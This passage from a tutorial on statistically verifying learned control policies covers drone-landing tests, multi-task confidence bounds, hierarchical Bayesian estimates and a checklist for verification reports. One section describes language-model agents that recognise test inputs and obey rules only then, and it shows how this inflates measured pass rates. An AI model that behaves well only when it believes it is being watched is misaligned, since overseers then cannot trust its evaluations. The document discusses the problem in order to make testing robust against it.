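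Sometimes it is unclear whether a test run should count as a pass or a failure. If a safety pilot takes over and lands the drone, the safe landing does not show whether the policy would have crashed. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for automatic braking, where the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Such reconstructions depend on a model and may not give a clear answer. For an approval test, it is safer to count every takeover as a failure, and the tester should set this rule before the test.

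### When tasks vary

The overall p can hide landing pads where the drone often crashes, just as it hid the windy landings.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels of sampling to bound the share of tasks on which a policy performs well enough.

1. Draw tasks at random from all the tasks that the policy might face.
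2. Run several episodes of each task and calculate a lower confidence limit for its pass probability, with a small error rate β.
3. Count the tasks whose lower limit reaches the required level.
4. Use this count to calculate a lower limit for the share of all tasks that reach the level.

The theorem accounts for the possibility that some of the limits in step 2 are wrong. If the required level is fixed beforehand, a simpler calculation is also valid. Let S be the share of pads on which the drone meets the requirement. A pad where the drone fails the requirement passes step 3 with probability at most β, so a randomly chosen pad passes with probability at most S + (1 − S) × β. Each pad is then like one toss of a biased coin, and the Clopper-Pearson limit applies to the number of pads that pass.

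With β = 0.001, the tester needs 135 landings without a failure on a pad to show that p ≥ 0.95 there. If 59 randomly chosen pads all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the drone meets the requirement on at least 95% of pads. This takes 7,965 landings, and a drone with p = 0.9999 on every pad would have only a 45% chance of completing them without a failure. A practical test would run more landings and allow some failures.

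Extra landings on the same pads cannot replace extra pads. With only 20 pads, the tester could claim no more than about 86%, however many landings each pad had. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that repeated episodes of one task are independent only once the task is fixed. The standard bounds therefore apply to the chance that a landing on a new pad succeeds only if every test landing uses a new pad.

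The guarantees were tested on simulated tasks that included running robots of varying mass and size. At 99% confidence, the guaranteed shares never exceeded the shares estimated from 10 million episodes in each environment. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution, and the move from simulation to reality is left to future work.

A Bayesian tester can use a hierarchical model, which gives each task its own pass probability and treats these probabilities as draws from a shared distribution. If that distribution is a Beta with mean μ and parameters that add up to κ, the estimate for a task with s passes in n episodes is

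(κ × μ + s) / (κ + n)

Suppose results from other pads suggest that μ = 0.97 and κ = 50. A pad with 8 passes in 10 landings then has an estimated p of 0.94 instead of 0.80, because ten landings are weak evidence compared with the record of the other pads. In a full analysis, μ and κ also have priors, which strongly affect the result when there are few pads. The Beta shape is another assumption, and it may hide a small group of very bad pads. The same model can describe several checkpoints from one training run.

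### Policies that recognise a test

A language-model agent may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that an agent changes its behaviour, but the effect on the pass rate could be large. If an agent recognises 80% of test episodes and always obeys the rule in them, but breaks it in 10% of all other episodes, the measured pass rate will be 98% when the real one is 90%. More episodes of the same kind would not correct this error. The tester can make the episodes harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from real requests,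 and can keep measuring the pass rate after deployment.

### What a verification report must state

Readers can check these assumptions only if the report describes how the tester obtained the counts. The table lists what the report should contain, with entries for an imaginary test of the drone.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact policy version and when it was frozen | Version 12, frozen before the first test landing |
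| Safety rule, time limit and treatment of incomplete episodes | The "until" formula with a 60-second limit; a hung simulation counts as a failure |
| p_req and c_req, with reasons | 0.95 and 0.99, from tolerable harm and the losses from each kind of error |
| Prior, and results under other priors | Uniform; Jeffreys and one sceptical prior in an appendix |
| Stopping rule and its false approval rate at p_req | One check after 129 landings, at most one failure allowed; 1.0% |
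| All counts and the posterior confidence | 128 passes, 1 failure, no exclusions; 0.99 |
| Number of candidates and earlier attempts | Twelve checkpoints compared on other landings; one final test |
| Number of different scenarios and seeds | 129, one for each landing |
| Operating distribution and known gaps | Ranges of height, drift and wind; no landings in rain |
| Evidence that the simulator matches reality | 20 real landings, with their results listed separately |
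| Accuracy of the checker | Caught 100 of 100 planted violations; 60 recorded passes reviewed |
| Types of failure | One touchdown above 2 metres per second |
| Results for each task, if tasks vary | Number of pads, landings on each pad and the worst result |
| Evidence about test recognition, for language-model agents | Not applicable |
| Changes that end the approval | Any retraining, new sensors, or use in rain or stronger wind |
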